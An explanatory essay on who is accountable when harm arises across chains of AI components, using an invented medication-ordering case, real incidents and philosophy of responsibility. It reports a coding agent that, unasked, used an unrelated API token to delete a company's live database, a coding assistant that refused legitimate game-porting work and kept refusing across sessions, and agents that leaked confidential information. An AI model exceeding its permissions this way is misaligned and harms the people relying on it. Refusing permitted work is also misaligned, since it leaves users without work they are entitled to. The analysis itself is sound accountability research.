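# Who is accountable when harm emerges from a chain of separately governed AI components

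## What is a chain of AI components, and what does accountability for it mean?

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out over several steps, using tools such as databases, web browsers or ordering systems. Few organisations build one from scratch. A business that wants an agent to handle its supplies often rents a model from one firm, storage for the agent's notes from a second, and connections to outside services from several more. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds plugins, retrieval systems and sub-agents to the list, each of which a different party may write or run. These firms form the agent's value chain, which runs from the maker of the model to the organisation that deploys the agent.

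When such an agent causes harm, the cause may lie in how its parts worked together, and no single firm may have done anything plainly wrong. Courts, regulators and philosophers have all worked on versions of the question of who must then explain what happened and who must pay. They use the words "accountable", "responsible" and "liable" in overlapping but different senses.

### One request through the chain

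Take an invented home-care company that uses an agent to reorder its patients' medicines. A software firm, the *system provider*, assembled the agent and licenses it to the company, which is the *deployer*. A repeat order takes the following route:

1. A care worker at the company, the user, asks the agent to renew a patient's order.
2. The company's application adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that tell the model what its job is and what it may do.
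3. The application queries the *memory vendor*, a firm whose service stores information for the agent and returns it in later sessions. Back comes the patient's medication record, as text.
4. The application sends the instructions, the record and the request in one bundle to a *gateway*, a service between an application and one or more models that routes, filters, logs or bills requests. The gateway picks a model according to preset rules.
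5. The *model provider*, the firm that trained the model, runs it on the bundle. The output is more text: the name of a tool and the details of an order.
6. If the company requires approval, the application holds the order until a pharmacist confirms it.
7. The application calls the tool, here an ordering interface that a *tool provider* supplies, and a pharmacy delivers the medicine.

The model in step 5 works only from the bundle, so it can detect an error in the record only if something else in the bundle contradicts the record.

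| Firm | What it controls | What it can see | Whom it has a contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (home-care company) | The agent's tasks and permissions; when a human must approve | Requests and finished orders, but little of what happens between them | Patient, system provider |
| System provider | Choice and wiring of components; its own prompts; the approval settings on offer | What goes out to each supplier and what comes back | Deployer, memory vendor, gateway, tool provider |
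| Memory vendor | Storage, retrieval rules, how it handles old records | Records and queries, but not what the agent does with them | System provider |
| Gateway | Routing rules, backup models, filters | Requests and outputs in transit; outages | System provider, model providers |
| Model provider | Training, safety testing, model versions | The bundle and the output, but not the patient's situation beyond it | Gateway |
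| Tool provider | The tool's code, access rules and availability | The order, but not the reasons for it | System provider |

Four of these rows draw on *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of lawyers listed what each actor in the chain does and does not control. The list omits memory vendors, and its closest match for a gateway is the "orchestration layer", so the memory vendor and gateway rows are based on what those services do. The contracts come from the invented case.

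The IMDA group observed that model developers have the most influence over an agent's basic behaviour but know the least about where it will be used, while deployers know the use but can barely change the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that managing risk upstream is not enough, because some risks arise only once a model is combined with particular tools in a particular environment. Other risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are still best dealt with at the source.

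The last column matters because a contract ordinarily binds and protects only the firms that signed it, a rule lawyers call privity. So the patient usually cannot enforce a promise that the gateway made to the system provider.

The firms in the table also govern their components separately. Each sets its own policies, ships its own updates and keeps its own logs. Software makers have long built on other people's code, but a vendor that had built a bought component into its product controlled the whole product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe how cloud services changed that. The supplier now runs the component on its own machines and keeps control of it, while the customer sends data in and gets data back. Typically no single actor controls the whole chain, and suppliers can change their terms or withdraw a service that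 a customer's application depends on. The chain may even differ from one run to the next, since one component's output can determine where the data goes, and its full shape may become apparent only after it has produced its result.

No one sees the whole chain, either. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, points out that each organisation in a chain can add prompts that alter the model's behaviour, and that each sees only its own. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon" beyond which a firm knows little about the rest of its chain. Commercial secrecy probably makes this worse. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers' knowledge of risks tends to stay with them rather than reach the user.

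### What real chains look like

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, and nine let the customer choose among model providers.

Some chains are short. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent, though it too has limited control over outside tools. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses configure their own agents, is closer to the home-care case. It runs on OpenAI's models, and the business customer writes the instructions and decides which actions need approval. Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically on a trigger can run without it. Staufer and colleagues describe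 the deployed agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's part.

The best source on the wider web of dependencies is a dataset from November 2026. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 major model providers and searched month by month for public reports of deals and partnerships between November 2022 and October 2026. They used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. After they merged duplicate names and dropped rarely mentioned organisations, the network had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. Each link is one type of relationship between two organisations in one month, so a long partnership counts many times.

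Google had the most connections (1,345), followed by NVIDIA (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Google also leads when only links in which one organisation supplies another with goods, services or access are counted, with 426, followed by Microsoft (331) and OpenAI (311). Some of these supply links pass through intermediaries. In the dataset, ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one.

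To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues calculated the share of links between companies held by the best-connected tenth of companies. They also computed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' shares. Its reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equally connected companies that would give the same score.

| Type of link | Companies | Share held by the top 10% | 1/HHI |
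|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Supply of goods, services or access | 1,705 | 79.2% | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |

Although 1,204 companies have links that concern models, those links are about as concentrated as if 28 companies held equal shares of them. A fault or policy change at one of the big suppliers can therefore reach many chains at once.

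The trend is less clear. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, because the top tenth's share generally rose between late 2022 and mid-2026 despite a dip in the first year. But they also report a rise in 1/HHI, which indicates a more even spread.

The numbers count reported relationships, not money or market share, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. Their starting list also biases the results towards companies close to the large model providers. The extraction looks fairly reliable. Of 50 relationships they tried to check by hand, 45 matched the source in every field, one had a wrong status, and they could not check the other four. A bigger drawback for anyone interested in agents is that the study divides the AI industry into layers but has none for memory services or gateways. It shows which companies are at the top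 of these chains but gives little information about the middle, through which much of the home-care order passes.

### An order that goes wrong

One day, while the home-care company is processing a repeat order, the memory service returns an outdated record listing a medicine that the patient's doctor has since replaced. A newer care note in the same bundle mentions the change. The usual model would have caught the contradiction, but it is down, so the gateway reroutes the request to a cheaper backup model, which misses it and produces an order for the old medicine. The company had switched off pharmacist approval for repeat orders, so nobody checks the order before it goes out.

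The patient takes the medicine and is seriously ill for a long time. The loss is €900,000. With the usual model, the application would have held the order, the patient would have suffered a lesser injury while waiting for the right medicine, and the loss would have been €300,000.

Each component behaved as its supplier's documentation allowed. The memory vendor warns in its terms that records can lag behind events, and the gateway's terms describe rerouting during outages as a feature. The backup model's provider tells customers to check important outputs. The system provider's manual allows a deployer to turn off approval for repeat orders. An auditor who checked each component separately might pass them all, but *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) cautions that properties verified in individual components may not hold when the components interact.

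### Accountable, responsible, liable

The most useful definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines the term narrowly, so that it can be used to test whether a given European official or agency is accountable. An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but if none are possible, Bovens sees only a non-committal provision of information. Transparency alone is therefore not enough. The operator of a gateway may list its outages on a public web page, but that doesn't give any particular forum the power to question the operator about them.

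Cobbe and colleagues apply this definition to chains of algorithmic services, and warn that it works only if the right actor answers to the right forum. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, likewise ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and in what circumstances. The accountable party has to be a person or an organisation. The IMDA group agreed that an AI agent is not a legal person and that nobody can meaningfully hold it to account.

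Moral responsibility, by contrast, concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes blame as a judgment about a past act, whereas accountability begins as a standing obligation to answer for one's actions and may later lead to punishment. The gateway's owner might have to account for the rerouting but deserve no blame because they have a good explanation.

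Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A regulatory duty is enforceable by a public authority, often before anyone gets hurt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that both can apply to the same chain in the EU. The AI Act assigns duties to participants along the chain, while the revised Product Liability Directive covers the makers of defective software and components. Complying with the Act does not by itself settle whether a participant is liable under the directive.

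Under a fault-based liability rule such as negligence, the patient must show that a firm owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused the injury. Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness but must still link the harm to something the rule covers, such as a product defect. The IMDA group was divided on whether strict liability suits agents. It would spare victims from having to trace a fault through the chain, but it would also treat a firm that tested thoroughly the same as one that did not.

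When several firms are liable, the law must also determine how much the victim can demand from each. Suppose a court holds the memory vendor, the gateway and the home-care company liable for the €900,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that firm can then recover the other two firms' shares from them, which is called claiming contribution. Under several liability, each firm owes the patient only its own share, so if the memory vendor has gone bankrupt, the patient goes without that vendor's share.

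*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests assigning responsibility by looking at each actor's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. In the home-care case, these factors point to different actors. The gateway's operator knew that a weaker model was answering but had no way to tell which record was right. The home-care company could have stopped the order by requiring a pharmacist's signature, but it did not know that the model had changed.

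## How can harm arise between components that each work as intended?

Suppliers test their components under assumptions about the rest of the system. The memory vendor in the home-care case could reasonably expect its customers to check old records, and the gateway's operator could reasonably expect a cheaper model to be adequate during a short outage. The patient came to harm because both expectations were wrong for the same order.

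*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, notes that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that letting AI agents interact can make familiar failures more or less common, for example when one agent's mistake feeds into another's work, and can create new failures that none of the agents has alone. Model providers are unlikely to find these failures in advance because, as the IMDA group pointed out, they would not have tested how a customer's memory, tools and outside systems interact.

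Real incidents are seldom pure cases of interaction, though. The best-documented one so far involved four firms and several avoidable weaknesses.

### The database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence of events:

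1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It searched for a way to do this and found an API token, a key that lets software give commands to a service, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
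4. The agent used the token to send a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out at once. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April, which fits Crane's account of a Friday afternoon, though The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data.

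Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation described guardrails against destructive actions, and the agent had standing rules about such actions. The rule the agent later quoted bans destructive git commands (git is a tool for managing code versions) unless the user asks for them. A deletion command to a cloud provider falls outside that wording, so the rule may have been too narrow as well as unenforced. Crane argued that rules in a prompt are only advice, and that the systems that carry out commands need their own safeguards. PocketOS contacted lawyers, and Crane left the question of the model's share of responsibility for a later article.

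In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the token was valid and that the company's API had treated the command like one from any automated script. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older API path that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay there. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that Railway's spokesperson blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. The spokesperson also said that much of the delay in helping PocketOS came from a support engineer who thought somebody else was already handling it.

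The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS could have chosen one limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. Railway's description of these tokens includes limits on where they work but not on which actions they allow, so it does not rebut Crane's complaint that a key for managing domains could also delete data. The companies also disagree about the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

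The agent explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which Crane called a confession. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's account of its reasoning is also generated text. The IMDA group cautioned that such accounts may not match what produced an action.

Outside observers disagreed about whom to blame. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* treated Railway's post as an apparent admission of some fault. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that people online mostly blamed Crane.

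The underlying problem was a credential that allowed more than the task required. Someone creates such a credential for a narrow purpose and stores it where an agent can reach it, and the service that receives it checks only that it is valid. A person who found the domain token would probably not have tried to delete storage with it, so its excess permissions had done no harm until an agent found it.

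A month earlier, a Claude Code agent had deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Chandler writes that the platform's founder, Alexey Grigorev, admitted relying too much on the agent. Grigorev's remedies were more backups, daily tests of restoring them and protection against deletion, none of which involved changing the agent.

### Memory that is wrong or out of place

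An agent's memory can be out of date, like the medication record in the home-care case. It can also contain the wrong person's information. A service that retrieves notes by similarity might return one patient's notes when the agent requests those of another with a similar name and illness. In both cases, the model can't distinguish the wrong text from the right text, so it bases its next output on the wrong text. Permissions can be out of date too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents working for different owners acted on approvals that had already lapsed.

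Memory can also carry an instruction or a judgement into work where it doesn't belong. A possible example comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which developers said had begun refusing to work on games in late October 2026. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own them. The developer wrote that around 27 October Claude Code had started receiving an instruction from the server against such work. At first it kept working. It began refusing only after the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected these projects, and it continued to refuse in new sessions on the same code. One commenter suggested that the project's memory or version history now contained a record of the refusal.

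Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic had not announced any change. In the suggested sequence, the supplier adds a rule, the agent records a conclusion about it, and later sessions treat that conclusion as a fact about the project. Removing the rule at the source might then not be enough to stop the refusals.

Stored records of an agent's work can cause harm even if no agent reads them again. Cursor had shared records of old coding sessions, mostly from 2025, with Fireworks, a firm that helped it train and run models. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that Fireworks exposed the access key to these records and an attacker used it to copy them. A few still contained customers' credentials. These led the attacker to other tools that Cursor used, and a credential from Cursor's internal systems then let the attacker plant a fake copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension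 in Cursor's extension marketplace. The fake was available for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, and at most 5,000 users may have received it. Anthropic's product had no flaw, and the people who downloaded the fake may have had no connection to the old sessions.

### Changes that customers do not see

When a gateway switches models during an outage, as in the home-care case, the application still gets an answer in the expected form, with no sign that it came from a weaker model. A change of filter can be just as hard to see. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose customer service chatbot runs on another firm's model. The model's safety mechanisms block ordinary shopping questions about cleaners or BB guns, and frustrated customers leave.

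Hopkins and colleagues also warn that a model update can bring new errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge, and that the deployer may be unable to reverse it. Even an update that improves the model can cause errors. Suppose the home-care application holds an order whenever the model's output includes the word "conflict". If a newer, more accurate model writes "discrepancy" instead, the application will let the order through. The model provider would have changed the wording without knowing about the application's rule, and the system provider would not have known the change was coming.

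A compromised gateway can do damage well beyond the requests it handles. On 24 March 2026, two tampered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that developers can install as a package, appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python software. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the compromise probably came through Trivy, a security scanner that the company used in its build process. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were not affected, because the image fixes the exact versions of the software it relies on.

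The tampered code tried to collect passwords, keys and cloud credentials. NSCC's *Security Alert* (2026), a notice from Singapore's supercomputing centre, warned users that the code ran every time Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) later reported no sign of compromise in the last 20 versions, a finding that the outside firm Veria Labs had also reviewed.

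### What gets lost between agents

An agent that delegates part of a task has to describe it to another agent, and the description can leave out conditions. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents dropped, narrowed or broadened price ceilings, limits on contract renewals and requirements for approval. The second agent may follow its instructions exactly and still do something that the owner had ruled out.

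A warning can also arrive and have no effect. In one software release scenario, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but nothing in the system enforced the block, and the release agent shipped the package anyway.

Sometimes no person has chosen the agents. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes an agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls another from company Z. The harm may come from how the three interact, and the deployer may not know that the other companies took part. In experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, whether an agent contacted another depended mostly on the wording of its task, and agents often ignored a directory of available helpers unless the task named what was missing. A small edit to a prompt can therefore change which firms are in the chain.

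### Measured failures in multi-agent systems

Most research on these failures builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version of the study, in which expert annotators examined five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that the dataset later grew to 1,642 traces (records of runs) from seven frameworks.

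MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines as follows. System design issues include violations of task or role specifications. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, and task verification covers missing or incorrect checks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate faults, gives shares for individual modes, including these eight:

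| Failure mode | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | System design | 11.8% |
| Incorrect verification | Task verification | 9.1% |
| Drifting from the task | Inter-agent misalignment | 7.4% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Inter-agent misalignment | 6.8% |
| Stopping too early | Task verification | 6.2% |
| Restarting the conversation | Inter-agent misalignment | 2.2% |
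| Ignoring another agent's input | Inter-agent misalignment | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | Inter-agent misalignment | 0.8% |

Inter-agent misalignment accounts for 32.3% of failures in total. The study attributes the numbers to its own agents' runs, but they may be MAST's original figures, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that agents seldom withhold information or ignore each other, and more often drift from the task or carry on when they should have asked a question.

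Better models help, but probably not enough to prevent all of these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes MAST's conclusion that better underlying models will not remove them all, because even skilled individuals fail in a badly organised group. However, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash in a comparison of three models. Some problems come from how a system divides the work. In a case study from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

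MAST mainly concerns agents that cooperate within one system. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied a setting closer to a chain of separate firms. They gave each agent its own owner, private documents and isolated computing environment, and recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers derived 20 failure modes from the records.

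The most worrying result is that no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim unless the rules of the exchange forced it to. If one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a document, the others accepted this and stopped trying. In a chain of such agents, one agent's error can therefore pass to the rest unchecked.

Successful results could also hide failures. In the contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements (42%) left both sides with less than they could have had. In another scenario, the vendor's agent revealed confidential information about what caused the incident, but the $24,000 settlement the two agents agreed on still passed all ten outcome checks, so a deployer who looked only at the outcome would have missed the disclosure.

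Shekkizhar and colleagues relied on automated tagging, with human checks on the important cases, and acknowledge that they may have missed some failures. They report which failures occur, not how often. Their study and MAST both used test scenarios, so neither provides a failure rate for agents in commercial use.

### Defect, carelessness or interaction

In the LiteLLM incident, a single component, the package, was defective, although the fault may have entered through the scanner. The tampered versions were dangerous to anyone who installed them, whatever else was in the chain, and inspecting the package alone could have revealed the problem.

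The PocketOS deletion looks more like a case of several careless firms, although the sources record no court ruling on it. Each firm could have found its own weakness without the others' help. Railway could have noticed that it had built a delay into one route to deletion but not into another. PocketOS could have found the token by reviewing its files, and Cursor could have tested whether its agent followed its rules on destructive actions.

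In the home-care case, testing each component separately would have revealed little beyond what the suppliers had already disclosed, which was that the memory service's records can lag and that the backup model sometimes misses contradictions. The system provider could have tested the two together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six components with three possible versions or settings each can be combined in 729 ways. If software picks the tools and agents at run time, some combinations do not exist until the task is under way.

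Whether an interaction counts as unforeseeable also depends on what people know at the time. A system provider might once have been excused for assuming that agents check each other's claims, but that assumption is harder to defend after 2,500 runs without a single such check. And a firm may be able to stop a failure it could not have predicted. A pharmacist who reviewed the order could have caught the old medicine without knowing about the memory service or the gateway. A 48-hour delay would have made the PocketOS deletion reversible, whatever led the agent to send the command.

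## Can a harm have many contributors and no one responsible?

A government policy passes through many officials, and if it does harm, each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejected the two usual responses, which are to hold either whoever is at the top or the whole organisation responsible. He instead asked whether each official had helped cause the outcome, and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In a 2004 reprint of the essay, *The Problem of Many Hands*, he pointed out that these criteria can make one official more responsible than another without implying that they owe a proportionate share of the compensation.

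The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, when she described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she later co-wrote, updates them for machine learning:

- Many hands: software comes from several teams and often includes other people's code. A pre-trained model makes this worse, because it is already the work of many hands when a customer starts building on it.
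- "Bugs": people treat software errors as inevitable, so nobody answers for them. If developers expect a skin cancer detector to be 94% accurate, they can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected errors.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for the humans behind it. Railway's spokesperson came close to this in blaming a "rogue customer AI" for the PocketOS deletion.
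- Ownership without liability: software firms keep the rights to their products but disclaim responsibility in their terms of service. The warnings in the memory vendor's terms could serve the same purpose.

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) defines the problem more narrowly than Thompson does. According to the definition quoted in the book's Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, the problem arises when we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but can't reasonably hold any of its members responsible. The book also distinguishes five normative senses of "responsible": accountability, blame, liability, having a duty to see to something in future, and being the kind of person who takes such duties seriously.

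According to the review, the book describes a version of the problem for each of the five senses of responsibility. So even if no firm in a chain were to blame for an injury, the victim could still be compensated, for example if one firm had promised to pay for any injury.

### Which firm in the home-care case deserves blame?

Philosophers commonly set four conditions for blame. The person must have contributed to the harm, known or been able to know what might follow, been free to act differently, and done something wrong. The table applies these conditions to each firm in the home-care case as if the firm were a person.

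| Firm | Contributed? | Knew or could have known? | Free to act differently? | Did wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory vendor | Yes, it returned the outdated record | Knew that records can lag, but not that this one did | Yes, it could have marked the record's age | Arguable, since it disclosed the lag |
| Gateway | Yes, it sent the order to a weaker model | Knew about the switch, but not about the conflicting note | Yes, it could have returned an error | Arguable, since it followed its published rules |
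| Backup model's provider | Yes, its model missed the conflict | Knew that the model makes mistakes, but not about this patient | Partly, since no provider can prevent every mistake | Doubtful, since it told customers to check |
| System provider | Yes, it combined the parts and let customers turn off approval | Could have tested the memory service with the backup model | Yes | Arguable, since one setting removed the last check |
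| Home-care company | Yes, it turned off approval | Knew that nobody would check repeat orders, but not that the model could change | Yes | Probably, though the manual allowed it |
| Tool provider | Yes, its interface passed on the order | No, the order looked normal | Hardly | No |

Causation is the easy part in this case. *Being implicated*, a paper on guilt and indignation, describes a harder one. A beam has trapped a man in his collapsed house, and three passers-by, unaware of each other, ignore his cries. Any two of them could have lifted the beam, but one alone could not. No single passer-by's failure explains his death, although all three failures together do. In the home-care case, a change by almost any firm would have prevented or reduced the harm. (Courts use their own tests of causation.)

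In real cases the causes may be much harder to find. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that computers can obscure how a person's actions led to a result, and that tracing the causes of an accident usually leads in many directions. But even when the causes are known, as they are here, most of the firms can answer that they knew only about a general weakness and had disclosed it.

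The home-care company looks the most blameworthy, because it removed the one check that did not depend on a model. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, explains why such judgements depend on how we describe the outcome. The outcome seems too much to blame on any one firm if we describe it as the patient's long illness, but it is clearly the company's responsibility if we describe it as a medicine order that went out unchecked.

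Still, turning off an optional step is a modest fault, and the illness was serious. Thompson accepts that after a large organisational failure, the harm may exceed all the blame we can fairly assign to individuals.

Under the stricter 2015 definition, the home-care case is probably not a pure example of many hands, because at least one member of the group did something wrong. It would come closer if the system had never offered pharmacist approval and long experience had shown that the usual model caught such conflicts, because it would then be hard to fault anyone very much.

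### How far each firm can see

The knowledge column of the table is weak for nearly every firm because each has its own "accountability horizon", as Cobbe and colleagues call it. The home-care company deals with the system provider and may never have heard of the gateway. The system provider knows the gateway but may not know who made the backup model. The patient, who has the strongest interest in an explanation, can probably see no further than the home-care company. Some of the firms may also be in other countries, and Cobbe and colleagues list cross-border chains and regulatory arbitrage (choosing a country for its lighter rules) as further obstacles to accountability.

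According to a review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, most proposed rules on algorithmic accountability assume that the creator, the vendor or the deployer can control the system, and Cobbe and colleagues' findings undermine that assumption.

Some of the ignorance persists even when the information is available, because people think finding it is someone else's job. In 2023, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus published a study based on interviews with 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power or not theirs to answer, and they tended to see such work as a job for the person before or after them in the chain. If engineers at every firm think this way, nobody does the work, even where a phone call to the next firm would be enough to get an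 answer.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that a supplier may create a risk without realising it, and then cannot warn others. Hopkins and colleagues say that even a complete list of suppliers may not reveal the source of an error, since different inputs to an AI system can produce the same output. They also think the lack of planning in these chains has encouraged firms to take on very little responsibility, which benefits the powerful firms.

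The horizon is a better excuse for failing to predict this particular accident than for failing to prepare for accidents of this kind. Thompson holds that an executive need not foresee exactly which subordinate will skip which procedure. But some patterns of fault are so common that a competent official should expect them and take precautions. Similarly, the gateway's operator doesn't need to know about this patient to realise that some customers use its service where mistakes injure people. It could at least tell them when it switches models.

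### Unpredictable machines and convenient humans

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming either one seems unfair, yet it still seems that someone should answer for the harm. Unlike Thompson's problem, which can arise in an office with no machines, this gap can arise with just one maker and one machine.

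The width of the gap depends on what counts as predictable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's suggestion that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. That is plausible for single errors. The backup model's provider could not have predicted that its model would miss this care note, but it knew the model would miss some contradictions and could have measured how many. Whether the provider deserves blame depends largely on ordinary human decisions about what to tell customers about that rate and which uses to permit.

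The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has pointed to the opposite danger, that a person who had little control is blamed. She calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to an article on AIhub, people in this position also correct errors every day, before any harm is done, and the AI then gets the credit for being reliable.

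In the home-care case, the care worker who requested the renewal is the obvious person to blame because their name is on the request, though they had no way of knowing about the old record or the backup model. If pharmacist approval had been turned on, the blame might have fallen on the pharmacist instead. Approval is a real safeguard when the pharmacist checks each order carefully, but it mainly provides someone to blame when they have to approve hundreds a day and see only the finished order.

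The three problems can occur together. Six firms contributed to the wrong order, none of them could have predicted the model's mistake, and an internal inquiry might still end with a warning to the care worker.

### Could the chain itself be responsible?

If no member of a group is fully responsible for a harm, the group itself may be. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, with views that can differ from those of their members. Their argument relies on a quirk of majority voting. Suppose the home-care company has three directors, who agree that they will turn off pharmacist approval only if repeat orders rarely contain errors and the agent will flag any that occur.

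| | Are errors rare? | Will the agent flag them? | Turn off approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two reasons and accept whatever follows, the company turns off approval, although two of the three think it shouldn't. The decision belongs to the company in a way that it doesn't belong to Director B or Director C.

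Pettit claimed that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members are, which he called a "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are drawn too quickly. The directors in the example also seem to bear some responsibility, because they chose to vote reason by reason, and Directors B and C could have objected when they saw where the votes were leading.

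Braham and van Hees (2017), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, proved more generally that, for a large class of situations, a decision procedure without a dictator can guarantee that somebody is responsible only if it allows responsibility to fragment. Responsibility fragments when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The firms in an AI chain don't vote, so the result may not apply to them directly, but the home-care case has the same pattern. The memory vendor is responsible for the old record, the gateway operator for the silent switch and the company for the missing check, but nobody is responsible for the combination.

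List and Pettit's theory works well for the board of a single company but is much less convincing for the whole chain. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write that AI agents might either form a group agent, as people do in a corporation, or interact like traders in a market, each responding to its own incentives. The home-care firms are closer to traders, because they have only separate contracts, with no common board or decision procedure.

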